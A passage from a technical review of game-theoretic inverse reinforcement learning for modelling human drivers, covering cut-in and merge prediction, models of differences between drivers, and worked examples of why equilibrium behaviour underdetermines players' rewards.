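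*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) uses four learned models to predict cut-ins (lane changes into a tight gap) on German highways. The simplest model treats the driver being cut off as non-strategic. An enhanced model gives that driver separate payoffs for yielding and for maintaining speed, and adds features for the driver considering the cut-in.

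The models are scored on F1, which combines the share of predicted cut-ins that happened with the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted. The simplest model scored 0.390 and the enhanced one 0.330. Predicting a cut-in every time would score about 0.35, since about 21.5% of the samples were cut-ins. The enhanced model had the highest overall accuracy, 76.4%, but always predicting that the driver stays in her lane would be right 78.5% of the time. Song explains that the models were deliberately trained to catch more of the rarer cut-ins, which lowered their accuracy. A third model, which adds features from the preceding half second, reached an F1 of 0.450.

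These scores can't show whether strategic reasoning helps, because none of these three models contains any in practice. Song assumes that cutting in is worth the same to a driver whether the other car yields or not. If p is the probability that the other car yields and U is the value of cutting in, the expected value is:

pU + (1 − p)U = U

The other driver's response cancels out, so cut-in data provide no information about that driver's weights, and the model reduces to a single driver's softmax choice.

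Some of the first driver's weights are also hard to interpret. Song reads a weight of 2.000 on safety as evidence that perceived safety strongly encourages cut-ins. But the fit restricted every weight to between −2 and 2, so 2.000 is the largest value allowed, and a wider range could have given a larger one.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) comes closer to joint learning. It fits a quantal response equilibrium to 819 video frames of left-turning cars and oncoming traffic at two intersections in Florida. It estimates payoff weights for both drivers and lets each driver's rationality coefficient change with the distance to the point where their paths cross. The payoff weights at each distance must add up to 1, so a higher coefficient may reflect stronger preferences instead of more careful choice. The researchers also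 kept the parameters from the training round with the highest test accuracy, which makes that accuracy somewhat optimistic for new data.

In *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions*, Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober (2025) used one neural network, without rewards, to predict the joint movements of everyone in a scene. They changed only how the network represented interactions, and tested it on four driving datasets, including INTERACTION. In one version the network learned from the data who influences whom, and in another it treated everyone as independent. Other versions used a fixed rule, such as that the road user who passes a crossing point first influences the one who passes second.

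Letting the network learn the connections made its predictions worse more often than not, while a well-defined rule often clearly improved them. A simple assumption about order can therefore help prediction, and it does not have to describe how people think. The probability of two drivers' paths always equals the probability of one path times the probability of the other given that path, whichever driver comes first. Mészáros and colleagues included swapped versions to test whether the direction affects how well the network learns.

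### Predicting driving and recovering rewards

In the search-and-rescue simulations, inaccurate weights still reproduced the players' behaviour. Khakpour and colleagues give a clear example of the same problem in real traffic, because they checked which parameters could be determined from their recordings. For 120 training vehicles, they changed one parameter at a time, solved the game again and measured how much the position error rose.

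The recordings determined some parameters well, including the weights on keeping to the preferred speed and on avoiding hard acceleration, but they barely constrained the weight on avoiding predicted conflicts with crossing traffic. For 71% of the 55 vehicles that had a crossing partner, varying this weight from 10 to 1,000 made no noticeable difference to the fit. Cars on crossing paths in these recordings rarely came close enough for the weight to matter.

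The conflict weight matters a great deal when cars come close to each other. Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 encounters in which two cars would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. With the conflict weight at 100, 43% ended in a collision, and with the weight at 1,000, 12% did. Raising both the conflict weight and the steering weight changed the cross-validation error only from 7.45 to 7.29 metres. Two sets of weights that predict the recorded traffic about equally well can therefore differ more than threefold in how often the simulated cars collide.

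The researchers recommend choosing the conflict weight to meet a safety target. This is sensible for building a simulator, but the resulting weight is not an estimate of how much the recorded drivers cared about avoiding a crash.

The models of how drivers anticipate each other fit the training vehicles almost equally well. The average error was 1.00 metre for the Nash game, 1.03 for independent prediction and 1.05 for the shared team cost. Each model had its own fitted parameters, which could partly make up for a wrong assumption about the other drivers. The differences became clear only when the researchers predicted new encounters from the route alone.

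Even a successful prediction supports the rewards and the model of anticipation only together, not individually. In the merging test, the prediction depends on the reward weights, the level-0 rule and the estimated levels. If through-lane drivers at that location have learned that merging cars usually wait, a model fitted without accounting for this may give them too low a safety weight and still predict the next merge there correctly. Testing the same weights at a location where drivers have different habits could expose the error, but Tian and colleagues tested at the merge where they had trained, and Khakpour and colleagues used the same four intersections for training and testing.

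## How the models represent differences between drivers

A model must allow for differences between drivers if it is to predict a particular driver or simulate realistic traffic. The 2021 method of Tian and colleagues uses the same reward weights for all merging drivers, so only their reasoning levels can differ. Other models let drivers differ in their attitude to risk, the weight they put on safety, their whole reward function, or how much they care about the other driver.

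### Reasoning level alone

Differences in reasoning level alone can produce both cautious and assertive drivers. In the merging game, when level-0 drivers choose at random, level-1 drivers go 27% of the time and level-2 drivers go 79% of the time. This approach also makes good use of limited data, because data from every merging driver help estimate the same three weights and each new recording adds only one unknown level per driver.

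However, a level affects only what a driver expects the other car to do. If the through-lane car has clearly stopped, going is worth 4 more than yielding at any level, and both drivers go 98% of the time. A driver might also brake gently and leave long gaps even when nobody is competing with her for space. She differs from other drivers in what she values. A reasoning level can't describe that difference, and her habits may shift the weights that the method assigns to all merging drivers.

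The algorithm also doesn't carry its estimate of a driver's level over from one recording to the next, so if a driver had yielded in ten earlier merges, that would not affect the estimate for the eleventh.

### Adding an attitude to risk

In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian and colleagues combine reasoning levels with cumulative prospect theory. In their simulations, a payoff of x counts as x^0.7, so doubling a payoff less than doubles its value to the player. Players also distort probabilities. If p is the true probability of the better of two outcomes, the player gives it the weight:

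w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 there is no distortion. At γ = 0.5, the value used in the simulations, a 95% chance counts as 68% and a 5% chance as 16%.

This distortion makes level-1 players more cautious and level-2 players bolder. The level-0 players in this model are followers, so a level-1 player is almost sure that the other will give way. The distortion makes her less sure and therefore more careful, so pairs of level-1 players reached their exits much more often. A level-2 player expects an assertive opponent who will rarely give way. The distortion inflates the small chance that the opponent will give way, so she takes more risks, and pairs that included a level-2 player succeeded less often.

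The model represents few differences between individuals. It estimates one γ for each player from all the demonstrations together, so only the level can change from one demonstration to the next. Both simulated players had the same γ, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a shared attitude to risk but does not test whether it can distinguish people with different attitudes. The experiment also used no driving data.

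### A safety weight for each vehicle

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, put the difference in the reward. They model intersections without traffic lights, where each vehicle i minimises the cost:

Jᵢ = own costs + wᵢ · danger from other vehicles

A vehicle's own costs cover reaching its goal, driving smoothly and keeping a reasonable speed. A driver with a larger wᵢ is more cautious. The danger between two vehicles is the same number for both of them, and it rises as they get closer or approach each other faster. This symmetry allows a single function, called a potential, to summarise everyone's incentives:

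Φ = Σ (own costs of vehicle i) / wᵢ + Σ (danger between each pair of vehicles)

If only vehicle i changes its plan, its cost changes by wᵢ times the change in Φ, so Φ never rises when the vehicles take turns improving their plans. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the plans this process settles on are a Nash equilibrium, so the model needs no leader.

For example, suppose giving way carries a delay penalty of 4 for either of two drivers, whose safety weights are 2 and 1. The delay adds 4/2 = 2 to the potential if the more cautious driver waits, and 4/1 = 4 if the other driver does. The potential is lower when the cautious driver waits, as one would expect. The opposite order may also be an equilibrium, though, and the starting plans can determine which one the calculation reaches.

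Chen and colleagues note that the rounds of turn-taking resemble steps of reasoning, although they are not strictly equivalent. On that reading, all drivers reason equally deeply but differ in what they value, which is the reverse of the 2021 method.

A neural network predicts each vehicle's weight from the map, the vehicle's goal and one second of everyone's past movement. The researchers took 4,707 scenes from two American intersections in the INTERACTION dataset and used 70% for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the model's errors, in metres, in predicting the next three seconds.

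| Model | Average error, MA site | Final error, MA site | Average error, GL site | Final error, GL site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.248 | 0.367 | 0.260 | 0.365 |
| No individual weights | 0.259 | 0.411 | 0.281 | 0.470 |
| No information about other vehicles | 0.425 | 0.768 | 0.356 | 0.659 |

Individual weights reduced the average error by about 5% at one site and 7% at the other, and the final error by more. Information about the other vehicles had a much larger effect. The model was also given each vehicle's destination, which makes prediction considerably easier.

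Chen and colleagues found that smaller safety weights went with higher speeds, and they interpret the weights as a measure of aggressiveness. But a driver may be moving slowly because she is waiting behind someone or has just turned a corner, so the weight could describe her situation during the past second as much as her character.

Changing these weights may also fail to simulate different drivers. Chen and colleagues suggest using the trained network on its own, because this is faster than solving the game each time. But the network computes the weight and the planned movement separately from the same inputs, so changing a driver's weight would not change her predicted path. The weight affects the path only when the optimiser refines the plan, as it does during training.

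### One reward for each kind of driver

*HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sorts highway drivers into styles and learns a separate reward for each style, whereas a safety weight changes only one part of the reward. It rates each moment of a recording as low, medium or high risk using two measures: the time a car would need to reach the current position of the car ahead, and how quickly it is closing the gap relative to the size of the gap. A clustering algorithm then groups the vehicles by how much time they spent at each risk level, and maximum-entropy IRL fits one reward per group.

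The groups contained 7,776 normal drivers, 2,297 cautious drivers and only 7 aggressive ones. The table shows some of the learned weights. Headway is the time a car takes to reach the position of the car ahead, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

| Feature | Normal | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −1.36 | −2.86 | −4.41 |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.49 | 2.90 | 10.10 |
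| Jerk | −3.28 | −2.82 | 6.19 |
| Headway | −0.52 | 0.17 | −1.30 |

The weights on headway match the labels, as expected, because the researchers used headway to form the groups. The weights on speed are stranger, since they suggest that aggressive drivers dislike speed the most. Fitting ten features to seven vehicles could easily produce this by chance.

Wang and colleagues then trained a driving policy on each reward and tested it on unseen recordings. The normal policy reached the end of the road in 91% of cases and collided in 7%. The aggressive policy reached it in 77% and collided in 14%, and the cautious policy reached it in 85% and collided in 3%. Testers of autonomous cars can therefore make simulated traffic riskier by adding more aggressive drivers. But Wang and colleagues did not compare separate rewards with a single reward for all drivers, so the study does not show that separate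 rewards predict drivers better. Much of the improvement over earlier methods came from training all the cars together. When the other cars mostly replayed their recorded paths during training, the normal policy succeeded only 64% of the time.

Multi-intention IRL avoids having to sort drivers by their outward behaviour first. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, describes the general form. Each trajectory τᵢ belongs to one of K hidden types, zᵢ, and the fit chooses the rewards R₁ to R_K and the types together:

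maximise Π p(τᵢ | R_zᵢ) · p(zᵢ), multiplying over all trajectories i

Two drivers belong to the same type if the same reward explains how both behave, even if one met heavier traffic and so spent more time at high risk. The disadvantages are that the calculation takes more computation and the analyst has to choose K.

In the merging game, if half the drivers go 79% of the time and half go 27%, a single reward fitted to all of them predicts that each driver goes 53% of the time, which matches the group average but no individual driver. A model with two types can use a driver's first choice to update its prediction. If she yields, the predicted chance that she goes next time would fall from 53% to 39%.

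Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, replace the separate types with a continuous scale. All agents share one reward function, which takes an extra input z that differs between agents. A neural network infers z from an agent's trajectory. The rest of the method follows Yu, Song and Ermon's adversarial approach. Sharing one function lets the method learn from many agents at once, which helps when there are many agents or their number keeps changing.

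On German highway recordings, adding the extra input z reduced the average position error from 5.03 to 4.93 metres. On recordings of aircraft near airports, it reduced the error from 670 to 596 metres. Gruver and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between runs, so the 2% gain on highways may not be reliable. The input has no fixed meaning. It could reflect what a driver wants, what she expects from others, or anything else that makes her trajectory unusual.

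### Caring about the other driver

The courtesy feature in earlier driving studies allowed a driver's reward to depend on someone else's. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, make this the main difference between people. For two players, their model is:

R₁ = r₁ + α₁ · r₂

R₂ = r₂ + α₂ · r₁

Here r₁ and r₂ are the players' intrinsic rewards, or what each wants for herself, and α is a player's altruism. A selfish player has α = 0, and a player with negative α is willing to give up some of her own reward to harm the other. The game is zero-sum if both players have α = −1, and fully cooperative, with identical rewards, if both have α = 1. Values in between give general-sum games.

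The idea comes from psychology, where Sawyer's altruism scale measures how much weight a person gives to others' welfare relative to their own. A related measure, social value orientation, expresses the balance as an angle φ, so that a person maximises cos φ times their own payoff plus sin φ times the other person's. A person with an angle of 0° is selfish, and one with an angle of 45° weighs both payoffs equally. Up to a change of scale, α equals tan φ. Koev notes that driving researchers have estimated the angle for surrounding drivers in planning, and for each driver together with the reward in IRL.

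Koev's own method learns one reward from mixed demonstrations and steers it towards a social orientation that the designer chooses. This could help someone decide how an autonomous car should behave, but it doesn't measure how human drivers differ.

Altruism is hard to infer from one pair of people. A driver who lets another car in may care about the other driver or may not mind waiting. Seeing her with a second partner who wants something different helps, because only an altruistic driver's goals change with her partner's. Villin and Dimitrakakis use this idea to prove a result about players who all follow a quantal response equilibrium with a known λ. If the analyst observes each player in two groups, and the groups behave differently enough, the observations determine everyone's altruism exactly and everyone's intrinsic reward up to a constant. In a two-player game, three people who meet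 in all three possible pairs would be enough.

The researchers tested their inference method on a simulated kitchen in which three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. The method received 1,000 trajectories, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. The errors below are scaled so that random guessing would give 1.

| Data | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the partner's outcome |
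|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |

For the last column, the researchers replaced one chef with an artificial partner that used the learned rewards, set its altruism to many levels, and measured how well the remaining chef did. They compared this partner with one that knew the true rewards. With data from three pairs, raising the partner's altruism reliably helped the chef. With a competing method that learned from one pair, raising it did not help and sometimes made things worse, because the partner's estimate of the chef's rewards was wrong.

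The simulated chefs knew each other's intrinsic rewards, and each was equally altruistic towards everyone. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider it reasonable to assume that people who are familiar with each other know each other's rewards, but this is less plausible for two strangers at a merge. The assumption about altruism would fail for a driver who gives way to buses but not to sports cars.

### One unexpected yield

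To compare these models, suppose a merging driver meets a through-lane car that goes 27% of the time. If she knows this and has the usual payoffs, she would go 79% of the time, but in this encounter she yields. This is weak evidence that she is unusual, because an ordinary driver would also yield in 21% of such encounters.

Each model explains an unusual driver by changing a different number. In the table, each number is set so that she would go only 27% of the time in this situation. The last column shows what happens if the other car then slows down and she now puts the chance that it goes at 15%. The row for risk leaves out the curved payoffs.

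| What differs | What the analyst would infer | Chance that she goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She yielded by chance | 92% |
| Reasoning level | She is at level 1 and expected the other car to go half the time | 92% |
| Safety weight | A clash is worth −14.6 to her instead of −6 | 77% |
| Altruism | α = 1.4, so she values the other driver's payoff more than her own | 86% |
| Attitude to risk | γ = 0.52, so she gives too little weight to the chance that he yields | 46% |

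The level-1 driver behaves normally once she can see what the other car is doing, because she was unusual only in expecting the wrong thing from it. The risk-sensitive driver stays hesitant because she still doubts an outcome that is now 85% likely. Altruism has to be surprisingly strong to explain the yield. With α = 0.5, an altruistic driver would still go 61% of the time, partly because the other driver also loses if both yield.

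The remaining models would reflect her yielding less directly. In Chen and colleagues' model, the safety weight comes from the previous second of movement, so it could reflect her yielding only after she began to slow down. The network would then probably give her a larger weight, and a smaller one when she sped up again. *HAD-Gen* assigns a style from the whole recording, so yielding once would be unlikely to change her group, and the model would still predict that group's typical behaviour. Gruver and colleagues' network would give her a value of z close to those of drivers with similar trajectories, but this value would not indicate why she yielded.

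These explanations fit her first choice equally well but imply different behaviour afterwards. A later section discusses whether more data could distinguish them.

### Whether the differences last

Using one encounter to predict a driver's behaviour in another assumes that what distinguishes the driver from others stays the same. None of these studies tests this assumption on real drivers, and traffic recordings rarely follow the same person across encounters. Villin and Dimitrakakis observe the same players with different partners, but those players are simulated and have constant altruism by design.

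Indirect evidence suggests that at least some of these quantities change. Tian and colleagues observed that drivers seemed to compete for the higher level at the start of some merges, and the safety weights in Chen and colleagues' model vary with speed. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Naumann and others in which preferences inferred from human driving varied considerably between scenarios. Wang and colleagues also suggest making the reward depend on the situation.

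How much it matters whether a driver's style persists depends on what the model is for. A traffic simulator needs a realistic mixture of behaviour at each moment, which it can have even if the same person is cautious at one merge and assertive at the next. But if an autonomous car uses a driver's behaviour a minute ago to predict whether she will let it in, the prediction depends on her caution lasting at least that long.

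## What equilibrium behaviour can and cannot reveal about rewards

Recording more encounters reduces sampling error, but even unlimited recordings may not determine the rewards. A player's reward depends on both players' actions, while her strategy gives probabilities only for her own. In the merging game, the merging driver has four payoffs, one for each combination of Go and Yield, but her behaviour reveals only the probability that she goes. If each player has ten actions, a player has 100 payoffs but only ten probabilities, which must add up to 1.

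Freihaut and Ramponi study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under a stated behavioural model. A single person's behaviour also leaves a set of possible rewards, but in a game the set can include rewards that would change what kind of game it is.

### One Nash equilibrium fits very different games

Suppose two players follow a pure Nash equilibrium in a game where each makes one decision. The analyst learns that neither player could gain by switching actions alone. For player 1, this compares payoffs only when player 2 plays his observed action. If each player has ten actions, player 1 has 100 payoffs, and the equilibrium places nine inequalities on ten of them and no restriction on the other 90.

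In a Markov game with a pure equilibrium, the restricted payoffs take the following form, where b* is player 2's observed action in state s:

R₁(s, a, b*) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b*) V(s′) − A(s, a), summing over next states s′

V can be any function of the state, and the V terms are the potential-based shaping that also affects single-player problems. A(s, a) measures how much worse action a is than player 1's observed action, so it is zero for the observed action and zero or more for her other actions. Payoffs when player 2 does something other than b* don't appear in the formula, so they can take any value.

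Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. In their version, each hunter gets 3 if both choose Stag, 1 if both choose Hare and 0 if they choose differently. Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria. An analyst who observes only (Stag, Stag) learns that Stag is at least as good as Hare when the other hunter chooses Stag.

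The table gives four games that satisfy this condition. All are symmetric, so each row lists one hunter's payoffs, with her own choice first. The second and third games come from Freihaut and Ramponi, and the fourth is an additional example.

| Game | Stag against Stag | Hare against Stag | Stag against Hare | Hare against Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag is always better | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
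| Extra equilibria | 2 | 2 | −1 | −10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

In the second game, a hunter prefers Stag whatever the other does, so she doesn't need to trust or predict him. The third game has two new equilibria in which one hunter chooses Stag and the other Hare. These depend on a tie: when the other hunter chooses Stag, both Stag and Hare give a reward of 2. They would disappear if Stag gave even slightly more.

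The fourth game doesn't depend on a tie. Each hunter prefers Stag whatever the other does, but they would both be better off if both chose Hare. The analyst can't tell from one equilibrium whether the hunters are cooperating successfully or are stuck in an outcome both would like to escape.

Fu and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran their method, which fits one player at a time, on Chicken. In their version, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both go straight, each gets −10. The method's data came from one equilibrium, in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, and each learned reward could depend only on that driver's own action.

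The method gave driver 1 a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight. Driver 2 got 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving. These rewards reproduce the equilibrium exactly, but neither driver's reward includes an extra penalty for crashing. If driver 2 met someone with the same learned reward, both would go straight, and each would lose 10 under the true payoffs.

As one remedy, Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only rewards that support every equilibrium of the original game. In the Stag Hunt, observing (Hare, Hare) as well would rule out every game in the table except the original, because Hare would have to be at least as good as Stag against Hare. The extra observation still wouldn't show which equilibrium the hunters prefer. This remedy also requires the analyst to know all the equilibria, and computing even one can be intractable in a general-sum Markov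 game.

### Noisy choices reveal an average

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) gives more information because the frequency of each action depends on how much better or worse it is. Taking logarithms of player 1's softmax rule in a one-decision game gives:

Σ π₂(b) R₁(a, b) = (1/λ) log π₁(a) + c, summing over player 2's actions b

The constant c is the same for all of player 1's actions. If the analyst knows λ and both strategies, the right side gives each action's average reward against the opponent's actual strategy, up to that constant. The analyst cannot tell from the data how much each of the opponent's actions contributes to that average. In a game with many steps, the same holds for action values that include future rewards.

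In the merging game's symmetric QRE at λ = 1, each driver goes about 42.9% of the time. Let x be how much better going is than yielding when the other driver goes, and y how much better it is when he yields. The true values are x = −6 and y = 4. The merging driver's behaviour gives one equation:

0.429x + 0.571y = −0.29

Any pair of values that satisfies this equation fits her behaviour perfectly. The table shows four such pairs.

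| x, when the other driver goes | y, when the other driver yields | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 4 | To do the opposite of the other driver (the true game) |
| −10 | 7 | The same, with more at stake |
| −0.29 | −0.29 | To yield slightly more often than not, whatever he does |
| 4 | −3.5 | To do the same as the other driver |

Even with unlimited data from this equilibrium, the analyst could not tell whether a driver fears a clash, does not care what the other car does, or wants to go when the other car goes.

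Knowing x and y would still not determine all four of her payoffs. Adding 5 to both payoffs she gets when the other driver yields leaves x, y and her behaviour unchanged, so we can't tell from her choices how much she benefits when he yields. Studies of courtesy need to know how much one driver's action lowers the other's payoff, but this can't be worked out from the affected driver's own choices without further assumptions.

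Freihaut and Ramponi argue that QRE rules out the unwanted Stag Hunt games, and give a numerical example. The hunters have rationality coefficients of 0.5 and 1, which the analyst knows. The first chooses Stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Let A, B, C and D be the payoffs in the order of the table's columns: Stag against Stag, Hare against Stag, Stag against Hare, and Hare against Hare. If the game is symmetric, the softmax rule gives one equation from each hunter:

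0.89(B − A) + 0.11(D − C) = −2.53

0.78(B − A) + 0.22(D − C) = −2.09

The solution is B − A ≈ −3 and D − C ≈ 1, which matches the true payoffs. A hunter therefore prefers Stag when the other hunter plays Stag and Hare when the other plays Hare, so this is a coordination game. An early version of the paper gives B − A as 3, but its equations yield −3.

This example relies heavily on the symmetry assumption. Without it, each hunter has separate payoffs and only one equation. The first hunter's equation then also holds if Stag is worth 2.53 more than Hare whatever the other hunter does, and the second hunter's equation has a similar solution. The example also requires the hunters to have different values of λ. If both had λ = 1, they would both choose Stag about 94% of the time and their equations would be identical, so a game in which Stag is always better would again fit.

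### When noise gives a unique equilibrium

One way to obtain softmax choices is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to each player's reward. The equilibria of the regularised game are QREs. Freihaut and Ramponi recommend this approach partly on the grounds that regularised games have a unique equilibrium. This is true of zero-sum games, but in general-sum games uniqueness also requires enough noise.

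A penalty kick shows why a zero-sum game with the entropy bonus has only one equilibrium. If the kicker shoots left more often, the goalkeeper dives left more often, which makes the kicker want to shoot left less. With two actions each, the players' responses can therefore agree at only one pair of probabilities. In larger zero-sum games, the equilibrium is unique because the entropy bonus makes each player's objective strictly concave in that player's own strategy.

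In the merging game, if the merging driver goes more often, the other driver goes less often, which makes the merging driver want to go even more. This feedback is why the game has three QREs at λ = 1: the symmetric one, and two in which one driver goes about 98% of the time and the other only 0.3%.

Enough noise removes the two asymmetric equilibria. A small change in the other driver's probability of going changes the merging driver's by at most 2.5λ times as much, because the advantage of going changes by 10 for each unit of probability and the softmax curve has a maximum slope of λ/4. When λ is below 0.4, this factor is less than 1, so each round of responses shrinks any difference between two candidate equilibria, and there can be only one. At λ = 0.5, there are three. The Stag Hunt can also have several QREs. If both hunters have λ = 4, they may choose Stag about 3%, 13% or almost 100%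 of the time.

The equation for average rewards holds at each QRE separately, even when a game has several. But an analyst who pools encounters from different equilibria can infer the wrong rewards. Suppose that in half the encounters the merging driver usually goes, and in the other half the through-lane driver usually goes. Each driver then goes in 49% of encounters overall. An analyst who treats this as one equilibrium and knows that y = 4 would infer x = −4.2 instead of the true value, −6.

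An analyst could detect this mistake from the joint outcomes, because both drivers go in only about 0.3% of the pooled encounters, compared with about 24% if they chose independently. The same rewards also allow three patterns of traffic, so an analyst who has the correct rewards still needs to know which equilibrium will occur to predict the traffic.

### The rank condition in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, both players' choices provide information about the same payoff table. Liao and colleagues use this to derive an exact condition for recovering the rewards. Let player 1 have m actions, player 2 have n actions, and Q(a, b) be player 1's payoff. Comparing each action with the player's first action removes the unknown constants from the softmax equations:

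Σ π₂(b) [Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = (1/λ) log [π₁(a) / π₁(1)], for a = 2, …, m

Σ π₁(a) [Q(a, b) − Q(a, 1)] = −(1/λ) log [π₂(b) / π₂(1)], for b = 2, …, n

The first sum is over player 2's actions and the second over player 1's. The second equation has a minus sign because player 2 wants Q to be low. Together they give m + n − 2 equations, which are linear in the payoffs when the analyst knows λ and both strategies.

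A payoff table has mn entries, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change either player's behaviour. That leaves mn − 1 unknowns, which is (m − 1)(n − 1) more than the number of equations. A 2 × 2 game has three unknowns and two equations, and a 10 × 10 game has 99 unknowns and 18 equations.

Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, Q(a, b) = θ₁φ₁(a, b) + … + θ_dφ_d(a, b). The equations then become a linear system:

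Mθ = c

M has m + n − 2 rows and d columns, and its entries depend on the features and the observed strategies. The weights θ are unique exactly when the rank of M, its number of linearly independent rows, equals d. If the rank is lower, some nonzero change v to the weights satisfies Mv = 0, so θ + v fits the behaviour as well as θ does. A 2 × 2 game therefore can't determine more than two weights, however often the players repeat it.

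Enough equations do not guarantee a unique answer, because some may be redundant. Consider a penalty kick in which the kicker gets θ₁ if the goalkeeper guesses wrong and θ₂ if she shoots left, her stronger side. Let x be the probability that she shoots left, y the probability that he dives left, and λ = 1. The two equations are:

θ₂ − (2y − 1)θ₁ = log [x / (1 − x)]

(2x − 1)θ₁ = log [y / (1 − y)]

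If θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1, both players choose left about 62% of the time, and the analyst can recover both weights from the equations. But if the kicker has no stronger side, both players choose left half the time whatever θ₁ is. The second equation then becomes 0 = 0, so the analyst correctly learns that θ₂ is zero but can't determine θ₁, the value of a wrong guess.

A small preference for one side makes θ₁ identifiable in theory but very hard to estimate. With θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0.1, the kicker shoots left about 51.25% of the time. After 1,000 kicks, the typical sampling error in this frequency is 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.25-point gap from one half. With θ₂ = 1 instead, the same number of kicks gives a standard error of about 0.36 for θ₁. Checking the rank alone could give an analyst too much confidence in how precisely θ₁ can be estimated.

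Liao and colleagues tested their method on simulated games with λ = 0.5. They used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 observations and repeated each test 100 times. In the first game, the players had four and six actions, and the payoffs had two weights. The errors in the weights and payoffs fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

In the second game, each player had six actions and the payoffs had six weights. The ten equations for these weights had too low a rank to determine them. As the data grew, the predicted strategies approached the true ones, but the estimated weights and payoffs did not necessarily do so. An analyst who checked only the predictions would have seen no sign that the payoffs were wrong.

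### Games with several states

In a game with many steps, each state can provide another m + n − 2 equations. If the same weights apply in every state, the combined equations can determine more weights than those from a single state. Liao and colleagues first recover action values from these equations, then subtract the expected value of the next state to obtain immediate rewards. The subtraction requires an estimate of the transition rule.

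They tested the method on a game with four states, six time steps and five actions per player.

| Sample size | Average reward error | Average error in predicted strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Ten times as much data reduced the error in predicted strategies by about 66%, close to the 68% that the 1/√N rule gives. The reward error fell by only 41%, and the predictions became accurate with much less data than the rewards did. Liao and colleagues' theory also gives a 1/√N rate for learning the feasible reward set, but only as an upper bound for large samples.

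Learning rewards in general-sum games requires more variation, because each player's choices give equations only about her own reward. A driver choosing between two actions gives one equation per state. To learn weights on progress, comfort and safety from one-step decisions, an analyst would need at least three states whose equations are independent.

In the merging game, a second situation could help determine the merging driver's payoffs. Suppose that on another stretch of road her payoffs are the same, but the other driver goes only 20% of the time because he is about to turn off. She would then go 88% of the time, which gives 0.2x + 0.8y = 2. Combined with the equation from the first situation, this gives x ≈ −6 and y ≈ 4. The result depends on her payoffs staying the same while his behaviour changes.

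### Restricting the reward

Known features help because they link payoffs that the data can't separate. In the merging game, an analyst who knows that y = 4 can recover x = −6 from the 43% equilibrium alone, but any error in the assumed value of y will cause an error in the estimate of x.

Fu and colleagues showed that correctly restricting the possible reward functions helps in simulated first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. They observed four bidders and learned the first bidder's reward in two ways. One used a neural network that could represent many reward functions. The other assumed that a winning bidder gets the item's value minus the price, and estimated only the average value. They then lowered the other three bidders' average values by 1 and tested how well a player with each learned reward would do. The table also includes a player who knew the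 true reward and one who kept her original bidding strategy.

| Method | Payoff in the original auction | Payoff against the new bidders |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Original strategy kept | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| One estimated value | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against the new bidders, the player with one estimated value earned 99% as much as the player who knew the true reward. The player with the neural-network reward earned 79% as much, which was no better than copying the old strategy. However, the one-value model had an important advantage because its formula matched the auction's actual rules. Researchers can learn what the winner pays from an auction's rules, but they have no similar source for how drivers trade time against safety.

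Freihaut and Ramponi consider a different restriction that needs no list of features. They assume that the reward is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of one part for each player's action:

R(s, a, b) = f(s, a) + g(s, b)

If player 1's reward in a one-decision game is separable, with the form f(a) + g(b), averaging it over player 2's actions leaves f(a) plus a constant. Player 1's action frequencies therefore determine f up to a constant. If the game is zero-sum, player 2's frequencies determine g in the same way. Separability removes exactly the (m − 1)(n − 1) unknowns that the equations could not determine. In a general-sum game, g has no effect on player 1's choices, so her behaviour can't reveal it.

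However, a separable reward can't include an extra penalty when both drivers go. The difference in reward between going and yielding must be the same whatever the other driver does, so x = y. In the true merging game, x is 10 lower than y. Fitting a separable reward to the 43% equilibrium gives x = y = −0.29, the third row of the earlier table. This estimate is unique because the assumption removes the drivers' reason to pay attention to each other.

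A model with several time steps can avoid this by attaching the cost to a state in which the cars are too close. Both drivers' actions affect whether they reach that state, so conflicting actions lower their future rewards even if the immediate reward is separable. The safety feature in Tian and colleagues' driving model works this way. Recovering the reward then also requires the transition rule and the values of later states.

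### How much data the analyst needs

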